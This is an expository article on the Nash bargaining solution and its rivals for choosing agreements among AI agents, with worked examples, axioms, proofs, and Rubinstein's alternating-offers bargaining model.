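# Using the Nash bargaining solution to choose agreements among AI agents

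## The problem of choosing one deal, and the rule in brief

The Nash bargaining solution is a rule for choosing one agreement when two or more parties could all gain by agreeing but would each prefer a different agreement. It selects the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains, where a party's gain is how much more it gets from the deal than from no deal. The mathematician John Nash introduced the rule in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), and his examples included trade between two nations and negotiation between an employer and a labour union. The rule belongs to cooperative game theory, which studies which agreement a group will or should reach, leaving out most of the details of how its members bargain.

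AI agents are programs that choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal. When two agents have different goals but could both gain from coordinating, they still have to agree on how to coordinate. Suppose two scheduling agents share a computing cluster. If they keep submitting jobs at the same hours, both lose time, and almost any fixed timetable would leave both better off. But the timetables differ in which agent gets the daytime hours. Telling the agents to cooperate does not help, because following any of these timetables would count as cooperation. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) argues more generally that when agents can share a surplus in many ways, it is no longer obvious what cooperating means, and they face a bargaining problem over how to divide it. If each agent holds out for its favourite timetable, they may end up with none.

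*Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) lists supply-chain contracting, wireless spectrum allocation, legal disputes and diplomatic coordination as areas where AI agents increasingly act as intermediaries. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022), Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind used the Nash bargaining solution to identify "high quality agreements" between agents playing Diplomacy, a game in which seven players negotiate over their moves before making them.

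### The terms and the formula

A deal is a joint plan or division that takes effect only if every party accepts it, so each agent has a veto. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) points out the resulting asymmetry between reaching a deal, which requires everyone's consent, and ending up without one, which requires only a single refusal.

An agent's utility for an outcome is a number that measures how much the agent values it. The numbers are set so that, given a choice of gambles, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility. Utilities therefore do more than rank outcomes. If an agent's utilities for three deals are 14, 8 and 4, a coin toss between the first and the third has an expected utility of 9, so the agent would rather have the toss than the second deal for certain. Nash took this definition of utility from John von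 Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of games. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, so multiplying all of one agent's utilities by 3, or adding 10 to each, gives numbers that describe the same preferences. This means we can't tell which of two agents wants a deal more just by comparing their utilities.

The no-deal point, also called the disagreement point, is the pair of utilities (d₁, d₂) that the agents get if they reach no agreement. An agent's gain from a deal is its utility from the deal minus its utility at the no-deal point. The feasible set contains the utility pairs that the available deals can give the agents. If the agents can also agree on a lottery, which picks a deal at random with agreed probabilities, the feasible set includes the probability-weighted averages of those pairs.

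The theory represents a negotiation by only its feasible set and its no-deal point. Garrido-Merchán (2026) writes a bargaining problem as this pair in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a reference work that translates game theory for researchers who train agents by reward. Once the utilities are set, it makes no difference whether the agents are dividing cluster hours or planning moves on a board.

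A deal is Pareto-optimal when no other deal makes one agent better off without making another worse off. Agents who settle on a deal that isn't Pareto-optimal have passed up one that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none.

The Nash product of a deal is the agents' gains from it multiplied together. For two agents with utilities u₁ and u₂, the rule is:

maximise (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) over all feasible deals with u₁ ≥ d₁ and u₂ ≥ d₂.

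With more than two agents the product simply has more factors, one gain for each.

The condition at the end of the formula is needed because two negative numbers have a positive product. A deal that left both agents 6 units worse off than no deal would score 36, and a program that only multiplied the gains could choose it. Kramár and colleagues guard against this within the formula by counting any negative gain as zero.

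Sometimes no deal gives every agent a gain. The product then never rises above zero, and the rule is no help in choosing a deal. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark that ranks language models by having them negotiate with each other, puts such cases in a separate category. It also counts a deal as mutually beneficial only if every party does strictly better than by walking away, because a party with nothing to gain may reasonably leave to avoid the risk and effort.

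### Four deals and one choice

Without an agreement, agent A gets 2 and agent B gets 1, so their no-deal point is (2, 1). Four deals are on offer.

| Deal | Utilities (A, B) | Gain to A | Gain to B | Nash product | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (14, 2) | 12 | 1 | 12 | 16 |
| Q | (8, 6) | 6 | 5 | 30 | 14 |
| R | (4, 8) | 2 | 7 | 14 | 12 |
| T | (5, 5) | 3 | 4 | 12 | 10 |

Both agents prefer any of the four deals to no deal. A likes P best and B likes R best, so neither can expect the other to give way out of self-interest. Q has the highest Nash product, which makes it the Nash bargaining solution.

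We can see why by comparing Q with P and R in proportions. Moving from Q to P doubles A's gain, from 6 to 12, but cuts B's to a fifth of what it was. Moving from Q to R raises B's gain by 40 per cent but cuts A's by two thirds. A move raises the product only when one agent's gain grows by a larger factor than the other's shrinks, and neither move does this. Because the comparison uses factors, it does not matter if A's and B's units differ in size.

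T fails for a simpler reason. Q gives A 8 instead of 5 and B 6 instead of 5, so T is not Pareto-optimal. Negotiators might still settle on T because the equal numbers look fair, but each agent's scale is arbitrary, so equal numbers don't show that a deal is fair. According to *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, human negotiators frequently accept an early agreement instead of looking for a better one, and their results cluster well below what was available.

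The obvious alternative is to add up the utilities and choose the deal with the largest total, which here is P. P has the advantage of creating the most value, if one unit of utility means the same for both agents. But B gets almost none of that value and can veto the deal. If there were a fifth deal worth (20, 0), it would have the largest total even though B would do better with no deal. Baumann gives this as the reason theorists do not usually count maximising the sum as a bargaining solution.

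If the utilities are amounts of money that the agents can transfer freely, they should take P, where the gains total 13, and A should pay B 5.5. Each then gains 6.5, and the Nash product is 42.25. Nash likewise concludes that bargainers with money as a common medium pick the arrangement with the greatest total profit and use payments to equalise their profits. Many AI agents will have no such medium, and A and B have none in the four-deal example. They also cannot use lotteries. If they could, agreeing on Q with a small chance of P instead would raise the product slightly above 30.

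A car sale is a simple example of the rule. Suppose the seller values the car at 8,000, the buyer values it at 10,000, and both care only about money. At a price p, the buyer gains 10,000 − p and the seller gains p − 8,000. These gains always add up to 2,000, so their product is largest when they are equal, which makes the Nash price 9,000. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of language models bargaining as buyers and sellers, uses this midpoint as its benchmark.

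The rule can give the two sides unequal gains. In Nash's own example, two people, Bill and Jack, can swap goods but have no money. The solution has Bill give Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. The ball goes to Jack although it is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack. If Bill kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4, which is a larger total but a smaller product, 56. Because Jack has so little else to gain, the ball raises his gain by a larger proportion than it lowers Bill's.

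### From the formula to an agreement

Kıbrıs distinguishes two readings of a rule like this. Nash meant it as a prediction of what rational bargainers will agree on. Others read it as a prescription, the deal that a good arbitrator would recommend. The prescriptive reading is more useful for someone building AI agents, because a designer can write the rule into the agents instead of hoping they arrive at it themselves. The predictive reading is relevant when the agents are language models that nobody built to follow the rule, and one wants to know how they bargain.

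Nash assumed that the bargainers are highly rational, equal in skill and fully informed of each other's preferences. In practice, agents have to learn those preferences, calculate the solution and then act on it. This process has seven steps.

1. Choose the rule. Nash's is the best known of several, and *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (2026) compares it with three others as ways for two self-interested agents to pick a joint strategy. The choice comes first because it settles what the designer has to measure. The Nash product needs a no-deal point but no common scale, whereas a sum of utilities makes sense only if the scales are comparable. Nash derived his rule from four conditions, or axioms, and whether they suit the agents at hand is the main thing to decide here.

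2. Set the no-deal point. Every gain counts from it, so an error here carries into every product. In a group of more than two it is hard to pin down, since an agent that fails to agree with one partner may strike a deal with another.

3. Obtain the utilities. Kramár and colleagues could use each player's estimated probability of winning the game. Agents that work for different owners have no shared scoreboard, and they may have reasons to hide or misstate what they want.

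4. Search for the deal with the highest Nash product. Four deals take four multiplications. A Diplomacy player has between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ legal actions each turn, and any action of one player combined with any action of another makes a possible contract, so no program can check them all.

5. Settle on the deal. Two agents that each run the search may come up with different answers, and even if they agree on the answer they still have to propose it and accept it. They need a protocol, a set of rules that say who may propose what, when, and what counts as acceptance.

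6. Enforce it. The formula takes for granted that the agents will carry out what they agreed, which is to say that the agreement is binding. Diplomacy's own rules make no such guarantee, and Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, describe agents that accept a contract and then move however they like.

7. Check the result against the Nash solution. For a sale, *Used Car Salesbots?* takes the gap between the agreed price and the midpoint and divides it by the surplus, so that a positive figure means the seller came out ahead. For deals with several issues one number hides too much. *PieArena* tracks both the total of the gains and each party's share of it, and on that measure Q has a total of 11, with about 55 per cent going to A, while P has a total of 13 and leaves B with less than 8 per cent.

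## What the rule assumes, and how it compares with other rules

Nash wrote down four axioms that he thought any agreement between rational bargainers should meet, then proved that the only rule that meets all four is to choose the agreement with the largest product of gains. A designer who rejects one of the axioms therefore has a reason to use another rule, and each of the main alternatives gives up at least one.

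### The four axioms

Let S be the feasible set, d the no-deal point, and F(S, d) the pair of utilities that a rule F picks, with F₁ going to agent 1 and F₂ to agent 2. Nash assumes that S is convex and compact. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Lotteries guarantee this, but without them the agents may face a set of scattered points, which needs separate treatment. A compact set is bounded and includes its edge, which ensures that some deal has the highest Nash product. Nash also sets aside cases in which the agents cannot both gain.

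1. Pareto optimality. The rule always picks a Pareto-optimal deal. In symbols, if y is in S, y₁ ≥ F₁ and y₂ ≥ F₂, then y = F(S, d).

2. Symmetry. If the problem looks the same from both sides, both agents get the same utility. In symbols, if d₁ = d₂, and S contains (b, a) whenever it contains (a, b), then F₁ = F₂.

3. Invariance to rescaling. Changing the unit or the zero point of an agent's utilities changes the numbers but not the deal. In symbols, if every u₁ becomes α₁u₁ + β₁ and every u₂ becomes α₂u₂ + β₂, with α₁ and α₂ positive, then F₁ becomes α₁F₁ + β₁ and F₂ becomes α₂F₂ + β₂.

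4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives. Removing deals that the rule did not pick leaves its pick unchanged. In symbols, if T is a smaller feasible set inside S and F(S, d) is in T, then F(T, d) = F(S, d).

Invariance to rescaling follows from the definition of utility, which leaves the unit and the zero point arbitrary. Nash reads symmetry as equality of bargaining skill. When the utilities are symmetric, symmetry also stops the rule from favouring an agent for reasons the utilities don't reflect, such as speaking first or working for the larger company. Independence is harder to justify, and most disputes about Nash's rule concern it.

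### Why only the Nash product meets all four

The Nash product meets the axioms. A deal that is better for one agent and no worse for the other has a larger product. Rescaling multiplies every product by the same number, α₁α₂, so the ranking of deals does not change. The deal with the highest product in a set also has the highest product in any subset that contains it.

The rule also satisfies symmetry. If two deals with different gains tied for the highest product, a coin toss between them would have a higher product than either. For example, gains of (2, 6) and (6, 2) each have a product of 12, but the coin toss gives expected gains of (4, 4), with a product of 16. A convex set includes these coin tosses, so only one deal in it can have the highest product, and in a symmetric set that deal must give both agents equal gains.

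The harder half of the proof is showing that no other rule meets the axioms. Nash's argument takes half a page, and Demuynck writes out every step in *Bargaining Solutions* (2026). To illustrate it, we can use the four-deal example, now letting agents A and B use lotteries. The Nash product is then highest for a lottery with a one-in-eight chance of P and a seven-in-eight chance of Q. A gains 6.75 and B gains 4.5, for a product of 30.375.

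Begin by rescaling. Let N be the Nash solution, and replace each agent's utility with its gain as a fraction of its gain at N:

v₁ = (u₁ − d₁) / (N₁ − d₁) and v₂ = (u₂ − d₂) / (N₂ − d₂).

The no-deal point is now (0, 0) and the Nash solution is (1, 1), so no feasible deal has a product above 1. In the example, P becomes (1.78, 0.22), Q becomes (0.89, 1.11), R becomes (0.30, 1.56), and T becomes (0.44, 0.89).

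Next, show that v₁ + v₂ is never more than 2. In the example the sums are 2 for P and Q, 1.85 for R and 1.33 for T, and no lottery over these deals can have a higher sum than the best of them. For the general case, suppose that some feasible point (x₁, x₂) had a sum of 2 + ε, with ε above zero. Because the set is convex, it would also contain the line from (1, 1) to that point. A fraction t of the way along this line, the product of the coordinates is

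1 + tε + t²(x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1).

When t is small enough, the t² term is too small to cancel tε, and the product is above 1. But no feasible deal has a product above 1, so no such point exists.

The triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2) contains every rescaled deal that leaves neither agent worse off than no deal. If a rule that meets all four axioms had to choose from the whole triangle, it would have to give both agents the same utility, because the triangle is symmetric. Pareto optimality also requires a point on the edge between (2, 0) and (0, 2), so the rule would choose (1, 1).

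The last step is to go back from the triangle to the actual feasible set. That set lies inside the triangle and contains (1, 1), so by independence the rule must pick (1, 1) there too. Undoing the rescaling turns (1, 1) back into N. Any rule that meets the four axioms therefore picks the Nash solution. (Nash's original proof draws a large square in place of the triangle, which also takes in deals that leave an agent worse off.)

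Pareto optimality can be replaced by the weaker assumption that the rule gives each agent some gain, however small. Suppose a rule with the other three properties picks (k, k) from the triangle, with k above 0. If we shrink the triangle by the factor k, the smaller triangle still contains (k, k), so by independence the rule picks (k, k) again. But by invariance to rescaling, it must pick k times its earlier choice, which is (k², k²). Both can hold only if k = 1, so the rule's choice is Pareto-optimal.

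### What rescaling does to the four deals

Suppose the developer of agent B records agent B's utilities in units one tenth the size. Every number for B grows tenfold, but B's preferences stay the same. The no-deal point goes from (2, 1) to (2, 10), and the four deals now look like this.

| Deal | Utilities (A, B) | Gain to A | Gain to B | Nash product | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
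| P | (14, 20) | 12 | 10 | 120 | 34 |
| Q | (8, 60) | 6 | 50 | 300 | 68 |
| R | (4, 80) | 2 | 70 | 140 | 84 |
| T | (5, 50) | 3 | 40 | 120 | 55 |

Every Nash product is now ten times as large, so Q still has the highest. P, A's favourite, had the highest sum on the old scale, but R, B's favourite, has the highest on the new one. If the agents had agreed to maximise the sum, B's developer could have secured R by changing the unit for B's utilities.

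One repair is to put the agents' gains on a common scale before adding them. Dividing each agent's gains by the largest gain it could get from any of the four deals gives P a total of 1.14, Q 1.21 and R 1.17, whichever units B uses. But there are many ways to normalise, and they can favour different deals. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a study of compromise among agents that cannot communicate, Treutlein (2023) considers adding up normalised utilities. He rejects this in favour of a bargaining solution because methods such as giving every agent's utilities the same variance can leave an agent worse off than it would be without a compromise.

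### Four rules for dividing one unit

The main rules are easiest to compare on a single problem. Two agents, A and B, divide one unit of a resource, such as an hour of computing time. If A gets the share x, B gets 1 − x. A's utility is x and B's is √(1 − x), and both have a utility of 0 if they don't reach a deal. Kıbrıs uses the same functions for a negotiation over a tariff rate between the European Union and a country that wants to join.

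The Nash rule maximises x√(1 − x). The product peaks where 2(1 − x) = x, so A gets two thirds of the unit.

In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proposed choosing the best deal at which both agents receive the same fraction of their largest possible gain. An agent's largest possible gain is the most it could gain from any deal that leaves the other no worse off than no deal. Here either agent could get a utility of 1 by taking the whole unit, so the rule sets x = √(1 − x), which gives A 0.618 of the unit.

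The egalitarian rule gives the agents the largest equal gains possible, regardless of each agent's largest possible gain. In this problem, that largest gain is 1 for both agents, so equal gains are also equal fractions of the largest gains, and A again gets 0.618.

The utilitarian rule maximises the sum, x + √(1 − x). A's utility rises at a constant rate of 1 per unit of the resource, while B's rises steeply at first and then more slowly. The sum is therefore largest when B's rate has fallen to 1, which happens when B has 0.25 of the unit and A has 0.75.

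Now double B's utilities, so that B's function is 2√(1 − x).

| Rule | A's share at first | A's share after B's utilities double |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| Egalitarian (equal gains) | 0.618 | 0.828 |
| Utilitarian (largest sum) | 0.75 | 0 |

Doubling B's utility numbers does not change the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky shares, but it does change the egalitarian and utilitarian ones. B now appears to gain twice as much from any given share. The egalitarian rule equalizes gains, so it gives B a smaller share. The utilitarian rule maximizes the sum of utilities, so it gives B the whole resource, which A has no reason to accept.

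This sensitivity is a fault only if the scales are arbitrary. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) describes a division in bargaining theory. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules treat utilities as meaningless numbers, while the egalitarian and utilitarian rules treat them as having a concrete meaning, such as willingness to pay. Agents that belong to one company and report their results in dollars have a common scale, and maximising the sum may be exactly what the company wants. Agents with different owners and separately trained reward functions have no such scale.

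### Why caution costs an agent part of its share

If B's utility were 1 − x instead of √(1 − x), the problem would be symmetric and Nash's rule would give each agent half. With the square root, B's share is smaller by a sixth of the unit.

A square-root utility makes B risk-averse, so it prefers a guaranteed share to a gamble with the same average. A coin toss for the whole unit gives B an expected utility of 0.5, the same as a guaranteed quarter of the unit. A, whose utility equals its share, would need a guaranteed half to give up the toss.

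Suppose the agents start from an equal split and each considers holding out for 0.55 of the unit, at the risk that the talks fail and both get nothing. A would accept a risk of up to about 9 per cent. B would accept less than 5 per cent, because the extra 0.05 adds little to its utility and failure would leave it with nothing. A can therefore hold out for more. As A's share grows, each further gain adds proportionally less to A's utility, while the same amount matters proportionally more to B. The Nash solution gives A two thirds, where both would accept about the same risk for a small improvement.

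Kıbrıs reports a general result by Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler that an agent does better under Nash's rule when its opponent becomes more risk-averse. The same is true of the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, under which the square root costs B about 0.12 of the unit. Changing from one to the other therefore softens the effect without removing it. (The result concerns deals whose outcomes are certain. When the deals are themselves gambles, the more risk-averse agent can sometimes come out ahead.)

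This is plausible as a prediction, since a bargainer who is afraid of losing the deal will usually concede more, but it is much less attractive as a recommendation. B's curve might mean that B dislikes gambling, or that B urgently needs the first part of the resource and has less use for the rest. In the second case many people would think B deserved more than a third, but the utilities are the same in both cases, so the Nash solution is too. An AI agent's attitude to risk may also be a side effect of training that its owner never chose. If the aim is an equal division of the resource itself, the designer should build that in directly, because none of these four rules will reliably produce it from utilities.

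### The dispute over independence

Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, notes that Nash did not name his independence axiom in the 1950 paper. Thomson prefers "contraction independence" to the usual name, "independence of irrelevant alternatives", because the usual name presupposes that the removed deals were irrelevant.

Nash defended the axiom with an argument about commitments. Suppose that two rational agents would agree on a certain deal if they could choose from a large set of deals. They should then also be willing to promise each other not to pursue some of the other deals, since that promise commits them to less than the full agreement does. The promise leaves them a smaller set, from which they should still choose the same deal.

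The axiom also resembles a standard condition on one person's choices. Someone who picks fish from a menu of fish, beef and pasta should still pick fish when the pasta runs out. Vartiainen (2012), in *Lecture notes on Bargaining and the Nash Program*, finds the axiom particularly suitable when an arbitrator proposes the deal, because an arbitrator is a single chooser. He points out that when two agents bargain, deals they never sign may still affect the outcome because the agents can use them strategically. Thomson records that Nash himself had misgivings about the axiom by 1953 and that Luce and Raiffa objected to it in 1957. They argued that removing deals can hurt one agent's position more than the other's, in which case the chosen deal should arguably change too.

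Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence with a condition called monotonicity. In its simplest form, it requires that if the feasible set grows while each agent's largest possible gain stays the same, neither agent ends up with less. Nash's rule violates this condition. Suppose the no-deal point is (0, 0) and the feasible set has corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) and (1, 0). The set is symmetric, so both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rules give each agent 0.75. Then new deals become available, and the corner at (0.75, 0.75) is replaced by one at (1, 0.7). Everything that was feasible before is still feasible, and neither agent's largest possible gain has changed. Whatever gain agent 1 demands, agent 2 can now do at least as well as before. If agent 1 demands 0.9, for example, the most agent 2 can get has risen from 0.3 to 0.73.

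Yet under Nash's rule agent 2 falls from 0.75 to 0.70, while agent 1 rises from 0.75 to 1. In the old set, agent 2 lost three units for every unit that agent 1 gained above 0.75. In the new set it loses only 0.3, so the Nash product keeps growing until agent 1 reaches its maximum of 1. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each agent about 0.77, so both benefit from the larger set.

Nash's rule doesn't necessarily treat agent 2 badly, because the new deals also improved agent 1's prospects. If agent 2 insists on 0.7, agent 1 can now get 1, up from about 0.77. Under Nash's rule, agent 1 gains a third and agent 2 loses about 7 per cent, which may seem reasonable to someone who accepts proportional comparisons. A stronger, practical objection is that if the agents themselves suggest the deals, agent 2 does better by not mentioning the new ones, even though they could benefit both agents.

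The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule creates the opposite temptation. Removing every deal that gives agent 2 more than 0.8 from the larger set leaves the old choice, about (0.77, 0.77), available. But it lowers agent 2's largest possible gain from 1 to 0.8, and the rule's choice moves to about (0.91, 0.73). So if the agents start with the smaller set, agent 2 can raise its utility from about 0.73 to 0.77 by proposing extreme deals that agent 1 would never accept. Under Nash's rule, proposing such deals has no effect, because a new deal can change the outcome only if the rule's new choice uses it.

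A designer who wants both properties must give up one of Nash's other three axioms. *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* explains that, among rules that meet those three, only Nash's satisfies independence and only Kalai and Smorodinsky's satisfies monotonicity. The two uniqueness proofs are similar, but Nash's encloses the feasible set in a symmetric triangle, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky proof fits a symmetric set inside it. The latter proof first rescales each agent's largest gain to 1, so that the Kalai-Smorodinsky choice has equal coordinates (k, k). The inner set has corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (k, k) and (0, 1), and symmetry and Pareto optimality select (k, k) from it. By monotonicity, each agent must get at least k in the full set, and (k, k) is the only feasible point that gives both agents that much.

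The egalitarian rule satisfies both independence and a stronger form of monotonicity, under which enlarging the feasible set never hurts any agent. But its choice depends on the agents' utility scales, so it can be used only when those scales are comparable.

For AI agents, the choice between Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky depends partly on where the list of deals comes from. When a program generates the candidates, agents can't withhold deals or add decoys, and independence is just a convenience because it lets the program compare two deals by their products without knowing what else is possible. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule first needs each agent's best possible deal, and finding a better one later changes the scores of all the other deals. When agents generate the candidates, monotonicity is more useful, provided someone can check that the extreme deals are real. The agents should agree on the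 rule before they know what it will give them. Nalebuff (2019) observes that when two approaches to a negotiation give different results, each side will pick the one that favours it. In the example above, agent 1 would argue for Nash and agent 2 for Kalai-Smorodinsky.

### Unequal bargaining power

Dropping symmetry and keeping the other axioms leads to the weighted Nash rule, which raises each gain to a power:

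maximise (u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂, where p₁ + p₂ = 1.

People usually interpret the exponents as bargaining power, and equal exponents give the ordinary rule. If both agents care only about their share of one unit, agent 1 gets exactly p₁ of it. With the risk-averse agent B, maximising x√(1 − x) gives the same answer as maximising x^(2/3) × (1 − x)^(1/3), so a square-root utility reduces B's share as much as having half of A's bargaining power would.

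Weights are a natural choice when agents act for groups of different sizes. Suppose one agent acts for three people with identical utilities and the other acts for one person. If all four people bargained separately, the product would include the utility gain of the three people three times, which is equivalent to giving their agent an exponent of 3/4 and the other agent 1/4. Weights can also reflect patience, since the more patient agent gets a larger exponent in models where agents alternate offers.

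A designer who sets the weights after seeing the deals can justify almost any of them. In the division of one unit, for example, every possible split is the weighted Nash solution for some pair of exponents. The weights may matter less when the list of deals is short. In the four-deal example without lotteries, Q wins for every weight on A from about 0.24 to 0.69. A designer who is unsure of the right weights can compute such a range to see whether the uncertainty affects the choice.

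### More than two agents

Nash's theorem extends to n agents almost unchanged. The rule multiplies n gains. As Vartiainen shows, the proof rescales the utilities so that the solution is (1, 1, …, 1) and places the feasible set under the plane where the utilities add up to n.

Some alternatives to Nash's rule can waste utility when there are more than two agents. Suppose agents 1 and 2 divide one unit of utility between them, while agent 3 can have any utility up to 1 without reducing theirs. All three have a largest possible gain of 1, so both the Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules choose the best point with equal gains, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Agent 3 loses half of what it could have had, with no benefit to the others. Nash's rule gives (0.5, 0.5, 1). Modified versions of the other two rules avoid this waste by continuing to raise the utility of any agent that can still gain without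 reducing the others' utility. Driesen (2015) develops a weighted form of this approach for groups in *Bargaining, Conditional Consistency, and Weighted Lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions*.

Nash's rule can also be justified without independence in larger groups, using Terje Lensberg's stability axiom, which Vartiainen presents in its two-agent form. Suppose a group applies the rule to all its members, then fixes the utilities of everyone except two agents at the levels they received. The remaining two face a smaller problem, made up of the deals that keep everyone else at those levels. Stability requires the rule to give these two agents the same utilities in the smaller problem as in the original one.

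Nash's rule passes this test because fixing the other agents' gains only multiplies the product by a constant. The unmodified Kalai-Smorodinsky rule fails it in the three-agent example. If agent 2's gain is fixed at 0.5, agents 1 and 3 can gain at most 0.5 and 1. The rule then gives agent 3 a gain of 1, although it gave agent 3 only 0.5 when all three bargained together.

Lensberg proved that Nash's rule is the only one that satisfies stability, Pareto optimality, invariance to rescaling, anonymity (renaming the agents makes no difference) and continuity (a small change in the feasible set changes the outcome only slightly). For two agents, the proof adds an imaginary third agent to build a larger problem close to a symmetric one, whose answer is known, and uses continuity and stability to derive the answer to the original problem. For larger groups, it shows that if no pair can raise the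 product of its two gains, no rearrangement among all the members can raise the full product, at least when the edge of the feasible set is smooth.

Someone who doubts independence may find stability easier to accept. Stability is also useful in practice. If five scheduling agents have agreed on a timetable and three have locked in their hours, the other two can rerun the rule between themselves without changing the agreement. Under a rule without stability, those two might have a reason to reopen the agreement.

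Stability assumes, however, that the agents who settle keep the terms of the group's deal, so it does not cover agents who leave to make their own deal. Hart, in *Axiomatic Approaches to Coalitional Bargaining*, points out that the straightforward extension to n agents considers only unanimous agreement and complete disagreement. Suppose three agents can share 12 units if they all agree, agents 1 and 2 can share 10 without agent 3, and everyone gets 0 if all cooperation fails. Nash's rule gives each agent 4, but agents 1 and 2 could leave and take 5 each. The 10 units do not enter the formula, because the no-deal point is what the agents get when nobody cooperates. Treutlein shows that Nash solutions can also be unstable in this way in his model.

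## Setting the payoffs for no agreement

In the four-deal example, agents A and B get 2 and 1 without an agreement, and the rule picks Q, which is worth 8 to A and 6 to B. Suppose instead that A would get 7 without an agreement. R and T drop out because they give A less than 7. Q gives A a gain of 1 and B a gain of 5, for a product of 5, while P gives A a gain of 7 and B a gain of 1, for a product of 7. The rule therefore picks P, which raises A's utility from 8 to 14 and lowers B's from 6 to 2, although the available deals haven't changed.

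The switch happens when A's no-deal payoff passes 6.5, so near that point a small error in estimating it changes the deal completely. The effect is smoother when the agents can divide things finely. If they share a total of S units of freely transferable utility, the Nash solution gives agent 1

u₁ = d₁ + (S − d₁ − d₂)/2 = (S + d₁ − d₂)/2.

Agent 1 gets half a unit more for each unit added to its own no-deal payoff or subtracted from agent 2's.

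Nash's axioms take the payoffs for no agreement as given, but these usually depend on how the negotiation fails. The agents may keep arguing, the talks may collapse by accident, or one agent may leave to deal with someone else. Economists modelled the bargaining process to find out which of these outcomes should set the payoffs in the formula.

### A model of taking turns

The standard model is Ariel Rubinstein's from 1982. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) surveys it and its extensions. Two agents divide one unit. Agent 1 proposes a division, and agent 2 accepts or refuses. If agent 2 refuses, it makes a proposal in the next round, and the agents keep alternating, with no limit on the number of rounds, until one accepts. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a share by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. Agents who never agree get 0.

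The model assumes a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each agent's plan is the best one available at every point in the negotiation, including points the agents never reach. This rules out bluffs. An agent can announce that it will refuse anything below 0.8, but the announcement has no effect if, when offered 0.6, the agent would do better by accepting than by refusing.

Osborne's lecture slides *ECO2030* (2018) start with shorter versions of the bargaining game. With only one proposal, the proposer takes the whole unit, because the other agent gets nothing by refusing. With two rounds, agent 2 makes the last proposal and could take the whole unit then, which is worth δ to it now. Agent 1 therefore offers agent 2 δ and keeps 1 − δ.

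When there is no last round, call the proposer's share x. An agent that refuses becomes the proposer one round later and gets x then, which is worth δx now. So the proposer has to offer δx, and has no reason to offer more. It keeps 1 − δx. Setting x = 1 − δx gives

x = 1/(1 + δ).

The first proposer gets 0.526 of the unit when δ is 0.9 and 0.5025 when δ is 0.99. As δ approaches 1, this advantage disappears and the split approaches the Nash solution of half each.

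This calculation assumes that a proposer gets the same share in every equilibrium. Avner Shaked and John Sutton found a short proof of this. Let M be the largest share a proposer gets in any equilibrium and m the smallest. By refusing, the other agent can get at most δM, so it accepts any offer above δM, which means m is at least 1 − δM. The other agent can also get at least δm by refusing, so M is at most 1 − δm. Together, these bounds imply that M − m is at most δ(M − m). Because δ is less than 1, M and m must be equal.

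If the agents differ in patience, the first proposer, agent 1, gets (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂). As the rounds become very short, agent 1's share tends to r₂/(r₁ + r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the agents' discount rates per unit of time. With rates of 5 and 10 per cent, the more patient agent gets two thirds. This split is the weighted Nash solution with exponents of 2/3 and 1/3 and a no-deal point of (0, 0), which is what the agents would get if they never agreed.

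Two of the model's assumptions may not hold for software. The first is that delay reduces each agent's payoff by a fraction of its share. If each round instead costs a fixed amount, such as a fee per message, and agent 1 both goes first and pays the lower fee, it gets the whole unit however small the difference in fees. The second is that the agents can divide the unit as finely as they like. If they have to divide a dollar into whole cents and δ is above 0.99, every division is an equilibrium. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* downplays this problem on the grounds that bargainers usually measure shares more finely than they measure impatience. Programs that exchange proposals within milliseconds over a short list of deals may well be an exception.

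### Delay and breakdown

*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares two reasons for reaching agreement. One is impatience, as in Rubinstein's model, and the other is the fear that talks will break down. In the second case, the agents don't mind waiting, but after each refusal an outside event ends the talks for good with probability p, leaving the agents with payoffs b₁ and b₂.

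Let (u₁, u₂) be the utilities when agent 1 makes the proposal and (v₁, v₂) the utilities when agent 2 does. Each proposer offers just enough to make the other agent indifferent between accepting and refusing, so

v₁ − b₁ = (1 − p)(u₁ − b₁) and u₂ − b₂ = (1 − p)(v₂ − b₂).

Multiply the first equation by (v₂ − b₂) and the second by (u₁ − b₁). The right-hand sides are now the same, so the left-hand sides are equal too:

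(v₁ − b₁)(v₂ − b₂) = (u₁ − b₁)(u₂ − b₂).

The two proposals therefore have the same Nash product, measured from (b₁, b₂). The point with the highest product lies between them on the edge of the feasible set. As p approaches zero, both proposals converge to that point.

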